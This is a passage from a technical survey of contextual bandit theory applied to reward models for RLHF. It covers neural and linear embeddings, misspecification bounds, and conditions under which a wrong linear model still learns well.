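The condition on λ₀ also prevents d̃ from being small. If every eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀, then log det(I + H/λ) is at least TK log(1 + λ₀/λ). With λ = 1, λ₀ = 0.1 and the same number of rounds and candidates, d̃ is at least 1,270. The bound d̃√T is then at least 127,000, although regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A smaller λ₀ lowers this minimum but requires an even wider network. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) proves that the bounds for NeuralUCB and its Thompson sampling counterpart grow at least in proportion to T in the worst case.

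Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant of NeuralUCB that uses the gradients of the untrained network as its features throughout. This variant is LinUCB with a fixed embedding, and its regret bound is comparable to NeuralUCB's. They expect NeuralUCB to work better in practice because it updates its features, and their experiments support this, but the regret bounds don't show a benefit from learning the embedding.

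### How a linear head generalises

Reward models with a linear head tend to rank new outputs better than implicit reward models, which have no head. An implicit model measures an output's reward by how much training has raised the output's log probability under a language model, as in DPO. To find out why implicit models rank worse, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models on the same comparisons (*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*).

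Their theory starts with frozen hidden states. Suppose a judge prefers an output with embedding φ⁺ to one with embedding φ⁻. After one small training step on this comparison, the linear head's score for any other output with embedding φ changes in proportion to

φ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻).

The reward depends on an answer's exact words only through the embedding, so when training raises the reward of the preferred answer, a paraphrase with a similar embedding gains reward too. In an implicit reward model, the change in reward also depends on which tokens the answers share, and training can even lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer. If all answers are one token long, both kinds of model amount to logistic regression, but on different inputs, so a linear form alone doesn't make a model generalise well.

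To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that expressed agreement with a statement. On paraphrased answers, the models with a linear head ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. They then trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on more realistic data. The whole network was trainable in these experiments.

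| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | other mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

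The linear head does much better when only the wording changes, but it scores ten points lower when models trained on chat are tested on mathematics and code. Models trained on mathematics are close to chance on chat and code with either design. A bandit algorithm could therefore do poorly on prompts unlike those already judged, because an embedding learned from one kind of judgment may not represent what matters for another. The confidence width computed in that embedding may not reveal the problem.

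The study compares two ways of computing a reward from a trainable network. In both cases the network adapts to people's judgments, so the linear head's advantage does not show that those judgments are linear in any particular embedding.

### Reward models that follow the policy

During RLHF, the policy (the language model that writes the outputs) also changes, so a reward model fitted to its early outputs may judge later ones badly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M to correct this by feeding the policy's current hidden states into the reward model. An added attention module selects information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own embedding before the scoring head. As the policy trains, R2M updates the attention module and the head but leaves the rest of the reward model frozen.

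New features can make a reward model less accurate until it adapts to them. The original reward model was 72.3% accurate on UltraFeedback's test comparisons. Adding the policy's hidden states without further training reduced this to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with another. After training, accuracy rose to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. In a separate test of the resulting chat models, untrained hidden states helped no more than random noise with the same mean and variance.

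R2M needs no new human labels. For each prompt, it trains on the outputs it scored highest and lowest as if a judge had preferred the higher-scoring one. A bandit algorithm could not count these pairs as judgments, because adding them to V would shrink the exploration bonus even though no judge had supplied any information. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to information in the policy's hidden states, and they report that retraining the head on such pairs without those states helps less. R2M can keep a reward model current, but it cannot replace OFUL because it has no confidence ellipsoid or exploration bonus.

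### Exploration with an epistemic network

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested exploration with a learned embedding on a large language model. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 comparisons, one for each prompt. Their algorithm updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons.

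An epistemic neural network represents uncertainty by producing many plausible reward predictions instead of one. The network that produces the embedding feeds a main head, which gives the usual reward estimate, and an ensemble of 100 other predictors. Each predictor adds the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random starting weights and one that is trained on the comparisons. Training brings the predictions closer together where comparisons are plentiful, and the random networks keep them apart elsewhere. The spread of the predictions therefore measures uncertainty, as the confidence ellipsoid does in the linear model, but without a design matrix.

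For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses. Each ensemble member predicts, for every pair, the probability that a judge would prefer the first response, and the algorithm queries the pair whose predictions vary most across members. The variance is 0.16 if half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, and zero if they all predict 50%. The judge's choice is equally hard to predict in both cases, but it could show which members are wrong only in the first case. In a linear model with small uncertainty, this variance is about p²(1 − p)² times the variance of θ·z, so the rule is a nonlinear analogue of choosing the pair with the greatest width.

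In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. Of the answer pairs, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the least variance, and "positive" and "Neutral." had the most. The ensemble had not yet trained on any comparisons, so these differences came from the existing embedding and the random heads. The embedding therefore already separated a difference in meaning from a difference in wording.

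Like neural-linear bandits, the ensemble is limited to representing uncertainty about how to turn the current embedding into a reward. It doesn't represent uncertainty about the embedding itself, because only the main head's error changes the underlying network, which stays frozen while the other heads train. Asghari and colleagues list deeper modeling of uncertainty as a possible improvement.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The offline method collects all its comparisons from the original model's responses, then fits a reward model and trains the language model. The tenfold gain comes from collecting comparisons from the language model's responses as it improves, adding a small positive constant to the training signal to prevent a collapse in performance, and using the ensemble to choose pairs. Updating the model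 online without the ensemble also did much better than offline training, so exploration with the ensemble accounts for only part of the gain.

The study also reports a thousandfold gain, with one million comparisons doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate after n comparisons with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

and extended both curves. A billion is 5,000 times the largest number of comparisons they tested. The curve also assumes that both methods continue to improve towards a 100% win rate.

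The result is sensitive to the fitted exponents because, under this formula, the gain grows as a power of n that depends on the ratio of the two values of b. If the gain is exactly 10 at 20,000 comparisons, reaching 1,000 at a million requires the exploring method's exponent to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230.

All the judgments came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converts its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the simulated preferences cannot form the cycles that human preferences sometimes form. The simulator also measured the win rates. The experiment shows that exploration can quickly find responses that a complicated, noisy judge prefers, but it does not measure the gain with human judges.

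*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, an earlier DeepMind study, used a frozen embedding and compared rules for choosing pairs. Querying the pair with the greatest variance did worse than double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward functions and shows the best response under each. This is probably because the variance rule can waste comparisons on responses already known to be poor. That may matter less in the 2026 experiment, where the language model producing the responses is improving, but the new study does not report a comparison of the two rules.

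Neither study tests the linear reward assumption. In the 2026 experiment, the exploring algorithm used nonlinear heads throughout and was not run with a linear ensemble. The other three algorithms used a linear head, and replacing it with a nonlinear one did not improve them. Kirin, by contrast, found that a small network beat a linear probe on a frozen embedding. The two results are compatible, because a trainable network can build any necessary nonlinearity into its last layer, which is the head's input.

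The linear bandit bounds also do not explain the data efficiency. For an embedding with 4,096 coordinates, the threshold d² is about 840 times the 20,000 comparisons that were enough here, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

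## What a uniform error in the linear model costs

A real judge's expected score is unlikely to be exactly linear in an embedding, frozen or learned, so a realistic version of OFUL's guarantee has to allow for some error. With 4,096 coordinates, an error of less than 1% of the reward scale is enough to make the best general guarantee vacuous.

### The misspecification level

For any weight vector θ, the expected score is the sum of a linear part and an error:

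r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) + Δ(x, y).

The misspecification level ε is the largest error that remains under the best choice of θ:

ε = min_θ max_(x,y) | r(x, y) − θ·φ(x, y) |.

Δ is the same every time a judge scores the same output, so averaging repeated judgments does not reduce it as it would reduce noise. Theorists call ε a uniform error because the same ε limits Δ for every prompt and output. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) uses the same measure for learners penalized for moving away from a reference policy.

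A single pair of outputs can show that ε is large. If two outputs have the same embedding but their expected scores differ by D, every linear function has an error of at least D/2 on one of them. In the earlier example, the network gave the same embedding to an answer with citations and one without. If judges score the answer with citations 0.1 higher on average, ε is at least 0.05.

The maximum also covers texts that no sensible model would generate, such as strings of random tokens. A learner that picks from sampled candidates can ignore these texts, so the relevant ε is the largest error over possible candidates.

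### One wrong reward

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, studied algorithms such as OFUL, whose regret is of order d√T whenever the reward is exactly linear. They proved that for any such algorithm, there is a problem in which the reward is linear for all outputs except one and the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T.

The proof uses the algorithm's low regret to show that it can leave an output untried. Let d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, and suppose that the algorithm's expected regret is at most d√T = 10,000 on every linear problem. Suppose also that one output is worth 0.5 and 40,000 others are worth 0, with embeddings that make the reward exactly linear. Each choice of a worthless output adds 0.5 to the regret, so the algorithm can make at most 20,000 such choices on average. At least one of the 40,000 worthless outputs is therefore chosen at most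 0.5 times on average, so with probability at least one half the algorithm never tries it.

If that output's reward is raised to 1 and the rest are unchanged, the algorithm receives the same scores as before until it tries the output. It therefore still misses the output with probability at least one half. When it does, it loses at least 0.5 in every round, so its expected regret is at least 250,000, or 25 times the bound for linear problems. The published proof needs only about √T outputs. It allows the algorithm to try the altered output a few times, because a few noisy scores cannot reliably reveal the change.

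The theorem matters less for free text than for a catalogue of a few thousand items. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs, no algorithm could find one excellent text if the other texts gave no information about it. With a catalogue, an algorithm that ignored the embeddings could test every item and achieve regret of order √(KT).

OFUL can also go wrong when it has tried every output. In a second example from Ghosh and colleagues, there are two outputs, whose embeddings are the single numbers 1 and 2. The linear model therefore assumes that the second output is worth twice the first. The true rewards are −0.5 and −0.3, so the second output is better. OFUL starts with the second output because its larger embedding gives it a larger bonus. After several scores around −0.3, OFUL estimates that θ is negative. The model then predicts a lower reward for the second output (2θ) than for the first (θ), so OFUL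 switches to the first. The scores there are around −0.5, which keeps the estimate of θ negative, and OFUL stays with the worse output permanently.

### An output hidden inside the error

In both examples ε is large, but a smaller ε can still do great damage if the embedding has many dimensions. The argument for this comes from Du, Kakade and colleagues, who used it in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) to show that reinforcement learning can take exponentially many samples even with features that approximate the rewards well. Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to bandits.

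The construction relies on the fact that in d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so. For example, two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016 in magnitude. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that K unit vectors can have pairwise inner products of at most ε in magnitude if d is at least 8 log K/ε².

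Suppose K outputs have these vectors as embeddings, and one hidden output is worth 1 while all others are worth 0. If θ equals the hidden output's embedding, then θ·φ is exactly 1 for the hidden output and between −ε and ε for the rest, so the linear model is correct to within ε for every output.

In an exactly linear problem without noise, scores for d outputs with linearly independent embeddings would determine θ. Here the error Δ cancels the small value of θ·φ for every output except the hidden one, so those outputs all score exactly 0. A learner that sees a 0 can rule out only the output it tested. Even if it knows all the embeddings and the value of ε, it has to test (K + 1)/2 outputs on average.

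The general result concerns a learner that must always find an output less than δ below the best, where δ is larger than ε. For some embedding with d coordinates, the expected number of tests is at least

½ exp( (d − 1)(ε/δ)²/8 ).

This bound assumes that every test reveals the exact expected score, so noisy judges can only make the task harder.

The result covers the worst embedding, and some embeddings are harmless. In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019), Van Roy and Dong point out that the features in the hard example are uninformative, although they allow an accurate approximation of the rewards. Each embedding does little more than label its own output. But a language model's hidden states are similar for similar texts, so paraphrases of a good answer would normally score well too and lead the learner towards it. Still, the hard case does not need a contrived arrangement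 of vectors, because random directions on a sphere have a reasonable chance of satisfying its conditions.

### What least squares can still find

A learner that accepts a larger shortfall needs far fewer tests. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, for any embedding with d coordinates, testing at most 4d log log d + 16 outputs is enough to find one whose reward is within about

2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. The learner chooses the outputs by a near-optimal design ρ, which exists by an extension of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, and fits θ by least squares.

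Take the noise-free case and write r_a = θ·φ_a + Δ_a for each output a, with every Δ_a between −ε and ε. With G = Σₐ ρ(a) φₐφₐᵀ, the estimate is

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σₐ ρ(a) r_a φₐ, and so θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σₐ ρ(a) Δ_a φₐ.

For any output b, tested or not, the error in the linear prediction is

φ_b·(θ̂ − θ) = Σₐ ρ(a) Δ_a (φ_bᵀG⁻¹φₐ).

Each tested output therefore passes on its own error, multiplied by φ_bᵀG⁻¹φₐ. In the worst case every Δ_a has size ε and the sign that makes its term positive, which gives ε times the average size of these multipliers under ρ. An average is never larger than the root mean square, and the mean square is

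Σₐ ρ(a)(φ_bᵀG⁻¹φₐ)² = φ_bᵀG⁻¹φ_b.

A near-optimal design keeps this at or below 2d, so the error is at most ε√(2d). The true reward of b can differ from θ·φ_b by up to another ε, so every prediction is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth. The learner may overrate the output it picks by this amount and underrate the best one by the same amount, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the scores contain noise of size at most β, then ε + β replaces ε in front of √(2d), and repeated judgments reduce only β.

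The earlier example, with an expected reward of s² and an embedding consisting of a constant and a number s between 0 and 1, shows the amplification. The best linear function is s − 0.125, with ε = 0.125. The optimal design tests only s = 0 and s = 1, where the rewards are 0 and 1, so least squares fits the line s. At s = 0.5 this line predicts 0.5, but the true reward is 0.25, so the error is twice ε. The bound from the proof is 1 + √2, or about 2.4, times ε when d = 2 and the design is exactly optimal.

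How much an embedding amplifies the error depends on how far the learner has to extrapolate. Lattimore and colleagues measure this by a number λ_q, the largest value that a linear function can reach on any output if it stays between −1 and 1 on q tested outputs, where the tested outputs are chosen to make that value as small as possible. No learner with q tests can guarantee a prediction error below ε(1 + λ_q), and a suitable learner can guarantee an error of about ε(1 + 2λ_q).

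In the example with s, a line that stays between −1 and 1 at both ends also stays in that range between them, so λ₂ = 1. If the learner instead tested s = 0 and s = 0.1, a line could rise from −1 to 1 between those two points and reach 19 at s = 1. For a real embedding, λ_q could be far below √d, but the best choice of tests is hard to compute, and the definition covers every possible output.

### The two results at 4,096 coordinates

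The table applies the two formulas to several values of ε, with d = 4,096 and rewards between 0 and 1. Its last column gives the number of tests a learner needs, according to the hidden-output result, to be sure of finding the one output worth 1 when the rest are worth 0.

| ε | Guaranteed shortfall, least squares | Tests required, hidden output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.18 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.0055 | 1.0 | fewer than 1 |
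| 0.05 | 9.2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 84 |
| 0.17 | 31 | 1.3 million |
| 0.2 | 37 | 390 million |

No output can fall short of the best by more than 1, so the least-squares guarantee gives no useful bound once ε exceeds about 0.0055. On a scale of one to five stars, the linear model must therefore predict the reward of every output to within about 0.02 stars for the bound to be useful. When ε is below this threshold, the learner still has to test about 34,700 outputs, each enough times to average out the noise.

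The hidden-output result gives a lower bound above a million tests only when ε is about 0.17 or more. For ε between 0.0055 and 0.17, these two results do not determine whether a learner can find a good output with a realistic number of tests. A linear model with an error of 0.05 could still work well, but no theorem about ε alone would show why.

With 34,700 tests, the hidden-output bound shows that a learner cannot always get within 6.8ε of the best output, while least squares guarantees getting within about 183ε. Both bounds scale with ε√d, so the gap between them comes from constants and logarithms. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that features suffice for efficient learning in the worst case only if a loss of order ε√d is acceptable.

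### Regret that never stops growing

For a fixed set of K outputs, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the regret of phased elimination is of order

√(dT log K) + εT√d,

up to logarithmic factors in T. The first term is the usual cost of learning. The second adds about ε√d to the regret in every round, however long learning continues. The algorithm doesn't need to know ε. If it does know ε, it can discard outputs more cautiously and so avoid losing the best one, which removes a factor of log T from the second term.

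For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.001, the permanent loss is about 0.064 per round. When K is too large to tighten the bound, the first term becomes d√T, which is larger than the second until T exceeds d/ε², or about 4 billion rounds. Until then, most of the bound comes from learning θ rather than from the error in the linear model. At ε = 1/√d, which is about 0.016, the second term alone equals T, so the regret bound is vacuous for any number of rounds.

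Phased elimination cannot handle new prompts, and ordinary LinUCB and OFUL can fail badly when ε is above zero. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features, θ = (0.5, −0.5), errors of size 0.1, and a million rounds without noise. During the first half, each prompt allows only one output, with embedding (0.1, 0) in odd rounds and (0, 0.1) in even rounds. The linear rewards would be 0.05 and −0.05, but the errors change them to −0.05 and 0.05, so the estimate settles near (−0.5, 0.5), with both signs wrong.

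In the second half, the learner chooses between an output with embedding (2, 1) and reward 0.5 and one with embedding (0, 0) and reward 0. It predicts a reward of −0.5 for the first. The exploration bonus has shrunk to about 0.37 by then, so the optimistic rating is still negative, and the learner picks the second output. Because that output's embedding is zero, its score does not change the estimate, and the learner repeats the mistake in all 500,000 remaining rounds. The same failure occurs for any smaller ε if the run is long enough. The failure depends on extrapolation, since (2, 1) is about 22 times as long as any embedding from the first half.

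A larger exploration bonus solves the problem. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) adds ε√t to the radius of the confidence ellipsoid after t judgments. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, t errors of size at most ε can shift a prediction by at most ε√t times the output's width, so the larger ellipsoid allows for them. In the example, this adds about 3.2 to the bonus of the output with embedding (2, 1), and the learner picks it.

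With the larger radius, regret is of order d√T + εT√d, up to logarithms, even when the prompts and candidates change in every round. The prediction for an unfamiliar output can be far off, but the learner cannot keep making such errors, because picking the output yields a score that reduces the uncertainty in that direction. By the elliptical potential lemma, the width of the chosen output averages about √(d/t), so the extra bonus averages about ε√t × √(d/t) = ε√d.

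To apply this correction, the developer needs to know an upper limit for ε. The correction also increases exploration, whereas developers usually reduce it by lowering the bonus weight. The change is small at first compared with OFUL's prescribed radius. In the earlier example, the radius was about 37 after 10,000 judgments spread over 4,096 directions, and ε = 0.001 adds 0.1.

No algorithm can avoid the second term in general. Lattimore and colleagues use the hidden output to show that some problem with K outputs forces a regret of at least

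ε · min(T, (K − 1)/2) · √( (d − 1)/(8 log K) ).

With two million outputs and d = 4,096, this is about 5.9ε per round for the first million rounds. Zanette and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for their more general setting, in which a learner makes several decisions in sequence.

### Average error and maximum error

Ordinary prediction does not suffer from the factor √d. Suppose that a learner receives n outputs drawn at random from some distribution, fits a linear function by least squares, and then predicts the scores of new outputs from the same distribution. Under standard conditions, its average squared error is of order

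d/n + ε².

With enough data, the typical error is about ε. For d = 4,096, ε = 0.05 and 400,000 outputs, the formula gives a typical error of about 0.11 if the hidden constant is 1. At the same ε, the guarantee for finding a good output is vacuous.

A search for the highest reward has to be right about the exceptional outputs. In ordinary prediction, a rare output contributes little to the average error, however wrong its prediction. The hidden-output problem with ε = 0.17 has about 2.7 million outputs, only one of which has a nonzero reward. Predicting 0 for all of them gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.0006 but does not help find that output. Du and colleagues stress that their lower bounds do not come from difficulty in supervised learning, which needs only a moderate number of samples when the data distribution is fixed. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*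 (2026) attributes the factor √d to geometry rather than noise, and identifies settings where it shrinks or disappears.

Ghosh and colleagues measured both kinds of error on data from Yahoo, where users had rated search results from 0 to 4. They grouped 20,000 ratings into 500 clusters, treated each cluster as an action worth its average rating, and fitted a linear function of 50 features by least squares. The average error was 0.15 and the largest was 0.67. The best uniform fit has a maximum error of ε, which can't exceed the 0.67 they found. It also can't be less than 0.15, because no linear fit has a smaller average squared error than least squares. For d = 50, the formula 2ε(1 + √(2d)) therefore gives a shortfall between 3.3 and 14.7, while ratings can differ by at most 4.

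These errors may come from sampling noise rather than from nonlinearity in users' judgments. Each cluster had only 40 ratings on average. If the ratings in a cluster of that size have a standard deviation of 1, their average is uncertain by about 0.16, which could account for all of the typical error.

A poor average fit shows that ε is large, though a good one does not show that ε is small. On any set of outputs, ε is at least the root-mean-square error of the best linear fit to the expected scores. For the judge who multiplied two cues, that error is 0.083, which is a third of the true ε but still 15 times the level at which the guarantee becomes empty for 4,096 coordinates. A researcher could apply this test to human judgments by collecting enough scores for each output to separate the linear model's error from noise.

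### Choosing the number of coordinates

A smaller embedding amplifies the error less and requires fewer tests. The table gives how many outputs least squares has to test and the ε above which its guarantee is vacuous, again for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Coordinates d | Outputs to test | Guarantee empty above ε of about |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81 | 0.075 |
| 64 | 381 | 0.041 |
| 256 | 1,770 | 0.021 |
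| 512 | 3,765 | 0.015 |
| 4,096 | 34,724 | 0.0055 |

But removing coordinates cannot lower ε, because a linear function of the larger embedding can give the extra coordinates zero weight. Going from 4,096 coordinates to 512 improves the guarantee only if ε grows by a factor of less than 2.8. In the example with citations, suppose the full embedding separates the two answers but the projection removes the difference. If judges score the cited answer 0.1 higher, ε rises to at least 0.05, and the guarantee is vacuous even with 64 coordinates.

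The best size also depends on how many judgments the learner can collect. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret is d/√T + ε√d. As an invented example of how the balance changes, suppose ε is 0.002 with 4,096 coordinates and 0.01 with 512.

| Judgments T | Bound with 4,096 coordinates | Bound with 512 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.41 + 0.13 = 0.54 | 0.05 + 0.23 = 0.28 |
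| 10 billion | 0.04 + 0.13 = 0.17 | 0.01 + 0.23 = 0.23 |

The smaller embedding has the better bound after 100 million judgments, but the larger one eventually has a better one. *When Do We Need LLMs?* reports a similar pattern in its LinUCB tests. Kirin's linear probe lost no accuracy with 512 components, but its ε may still have risen. Zhu proved that a learner also cannot find the right size by trial without substantial added regret.

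An alternative is to keep all the coordinates and assume that only a few matter. Lattimore and colleagues were only modestly optimistic that such sparsity would reduce the factor √d, but Dong and Yang (2023) show in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* that it can. If θ has only s nonzero coordinates, their algorithm finds an output whose reward is within a constant multiple of ε of the best. It lists every choice of s coordinates together with a grid of possible weights. It then looks for an output on which two of these guesses clearly disagree and tests it, and the score rules out at least one of the two guesses.

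The number of tests is of order (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s coordinates out of d. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, this is about 410,000 if one coordinate matters and 84 billion if two do. Dong and Yang also prove that a shortfall growing more slowly than sε requires a number of tests exponential in s. A shortfall of order sε can be reached with a number of tests polynomial in s/ε. Ignoring constants, sε is smaller than ε√d when s is below 64. However, these results require θ to be sparse in the given coordinates, and a quality that judges care about may depend on a combination of hundreds of hidden-state coordinates.

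## Conditions under which a wrong linear model still learns well

The loss of about ε√d per round is the worst case over all problems in which the linear model is wrong by up to ε. A learner does much better in some of these problems because large errors are rare, the errors are small compared with the differences in reward, or the errors don't change which output ranks first. The papers that propose these conditions don't test them on human judgments of text, but each condition suggests a measurement that would do so. Let e(x, y) be the error of the linear model, and let Δ again be the suboptimality gap.

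### A small average error

The misspecification level ε is a maximum over all prompts and outputs, but the learner's estimate depends only on outputs that judges have scored. If e₁, …, eₜ are the model's errors on those outputs, they shift the prediction for an output of width w by at most

w √(e₁² + … + eₜ²) = w ē √t,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Here ē is the root-mean-square error on the judged outputs. To allow for the errors, OFUL's radius therefore has to grow by ē√t instead of ε√t. Errors also affect regret directly when the model underrates the best output or overrates the chosen one, but errors on all other outputs drop out. If ē covers the best output of each round as well as the judged ones, regret is of order d√T + ēT√d.

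Suppose one in 10,000 of these outputs has an error of 0.1 and the rest have errors of 0.001. With 4,096 coordinates, ε√d is 6.4, which is several times the reward scale. But ē is 0.0014, so ē√d is 0.09.

Enlarging the radius requires an upper limit on the error in advance. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile, Mohri and Zimmert, 2020) removes this requirement with an algorithm that achieves regret of order d√T + εT√d without being given ε. Takemura and colleagues proved a similar bound for SupLinUCB in 2021. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* recommends running copies of an algorithm with different guesses for ε and using a second algorithm to choose among them. If each guess is double the last, 11 guesses cover the range from 0.001 to 1.

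Human judgments could well be close to linear for ordinary answers and far from linear for strange texts, which would make ē much smaller than ε. But with 4,096 coordinates, ē must be below 0.0016 to keep ē√d below 0.1. The best linear fit to the judge who multiplies two cues has an ē about 50 times this limit, and ē may be even larger for an optimistic learner, because such a learner seeks out unusual outputs.

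To measure ē, a researcher could have two separate groups of judges score the outputs a learner chose and the best known answer to each prompt. For each output, the researcher subtracts the linear prediction from each group's average score and multiplies the two differences. The noise in the two groups is independent, so it cancels on average, and the mean product estimates ē². If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1,000 outputs with ten judgments per group (20,000 in all) would be enough to detect an error of 0.05 at about three standard errors. Detecting an error of 0.0016 on the same outputs would take about 20 million judgments. The linear prediction must come from other judgments, and its estimation error raises the mean product, so the test gives an upper limit on ē for the best linear function.

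### Errors that are small compared with the gap

The permanent loss disappears if ε is below about Δ/√d, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*. Their Δ is the smallest nonzero gap in any round, so they allow exact ties for the best action.

The algorithm DS-OFUL chooses outputs as OFUL does but adds a judgment to its data only if the output's width is at least a threshold Γ. Each judgment it keeps reduces the remaining uncertainty, so it keeps at most about d/Γ² of them, however long it runs. The errors therefore add at most about ε√d/Γ to the radius, whereas in ordinary OFUL their effect grows with √t. When the chosen output's width is below Γ, the loss in that round is of order ε√d + Γ√d, which is less than Δ if ε and Γ are small enough. Any nonzero loss is at least Δ, so the loss in these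 rounds must then be zero. All the regret comes from the rounds whose judgments the algorithm keeps, and it is of order d²/Δ for any T. SupLinUCB achieves the same rate without knowing Δ.

Constant regret can still be very large, because the bound contains d². The guarantee also holds only with high probability. If it has a 1% chance of failing, expected regret can grow by up to 0.01 per round.

With Δ = 0.2 and 4,096 coordinates, Δ/√d is about 0.003. The constants in the theorem make the actual limit on ε much stricter. With noise of size R = 0.5, a failure probability of 1%, and θ and all embeddings of length at most 1, ε must be below about 0.000005.

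In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues adapt the hidden-output argument to show that efficient learning is impossible when ε is above Δ/√d, up to logarithmic factors. If the hidden output is worth 0.2 instead of 1 and there are a million outputs, the construction needs an ε of about 0.033. The learner then loses 0.2 per round until it finds the output, which takes half a million tests on average. Regret grows in proportion to T only while there are fewer rounds than outputs, as is always the case for free text, because a learner with more rounds can try every output. With these constants, neither result settles whether efficient learning is possible when ε is between 0.000005 and 0.033.

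Human judgments are unlikely to meet the condition literally, because Δ is the smallest gap over all prompts. If the best candidate's lead over the next is exponentially distributed across prompts with a mean of 0.1, the smallest lead among 10,000 prompts is about 0.00001. However, the developer can set Γ using a chosen tolerance, such as 0.2, in place of the true Δ, because the proof bounds the loss in skipped rounds by whatever value was used. If ε is small enough for that tolerance, the learner loses less than 0.2 in all but a limited number of rounds, even when many gaps are smaller.

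A researcher could estimate the distribution of gaps by repeatedly scoring the two leading candidates on many prompts. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring one gap with a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 scores per candidate.

### Errors that shrink near the best output

A learner that has nearly finished learning chooses mostly good outputs, so errors on bad ones should matter less. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023) formalise this in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*. They allow the error on each output to be at most a fixed fraction ρ of that output's shortfall:

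|e(x, y)| ≤ ρ · ( maxᵧ′ r(x, y′) − r(x, y) ).

The linear model's error may be large on a poor output but must be zero on the best one. Liu and colleagues prove that LinUCB then keeps regret of order √T, provided ρ is small enough. Their argument uses the regret to bound the errors. If the learner's regret so far is low, the errors in its data are small, so its estimate is accurate and its regret stays low.

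The argument works if ρ is at most 1/(1 + 4√W), where W = 2d log(1 + T/(λd)) is the limit on the sum of squared widths from the elliptical potential lemma. Doubling LinUCB's radius from β to 2β leaves room for the errors. As long as the errors so far shift each prediction by at most β times its width, the loss in a round is at most 4βw/(1 − ρ), so the squared losses add up to at most 16β²W/(1 − ρ)². The squared errors add up to at most ρ² times this amount, and the bound on ρ keeps their sum within β², as the argument requires.

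With two features, λ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, ρ can be at most 0.041 under this condition. With 4,096 coordinates and a million rounds, it can be at most 0.0012, so the error on an output worth 0.5 less than the best can be at most 0.0006. The condition is very strict in high dimensions, but a learner that satisfies it has no permanent loss.

A linear model's errors might shrink near the best output, as they do for the judge who multiplies two cues. If the cues are u and v, the judge's score is uv. The linear function u + v − 1 is exact at the best output, where both cues are 1, and its error elsewhere is (1 − u)(1 − v). Over all outputs, ρ is 1, which is far too large. Among outputs with both cues at or above 0.9, ρ is only 0.053, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance. A language model that already writes good answers might produce candidates in such a region.

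However, the same θ must give the exact reward of the best answer to every prompt. Learning from comparisons between answers to the same prompt relaxes this requirement, because an error shared by all those answers cancels. To test the condition, a researcher could group outputs by their estimated shortfall and estimate the average error in each group with two sets of judges, as above. If the condition holds, the average error should fall towards zero as the shortfall does.

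### Wrong values and the right ranking

A learner needs to know which output is best, and a linear model can identify it even when its predicted rewards are far off. In an example from *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), two outputs each have one feature, with values 3 and 1, and their true rewards are 20 and 18. Any linear model predicts that the first reward is three times the second, so its error on at least one output is 8.5 or more, although the true rewards differ by only 2. Without noise, the least-squares estimate of the weight θ is a weighted average of 20/3 and 18, whatever mixture of the two outputs the learner has tested. The estimate is therefore positive, so the model ranks the first output higher.

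Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of reward lists with this property a robust region. A problem belongs to it if the least-squares fit ranks the true best output first for every possible mixture of tests. They prove that on these problems, unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T, and so does ε-greedy if it explores in round t with probability 1/√t. They extend both results to problems with changing contexts.

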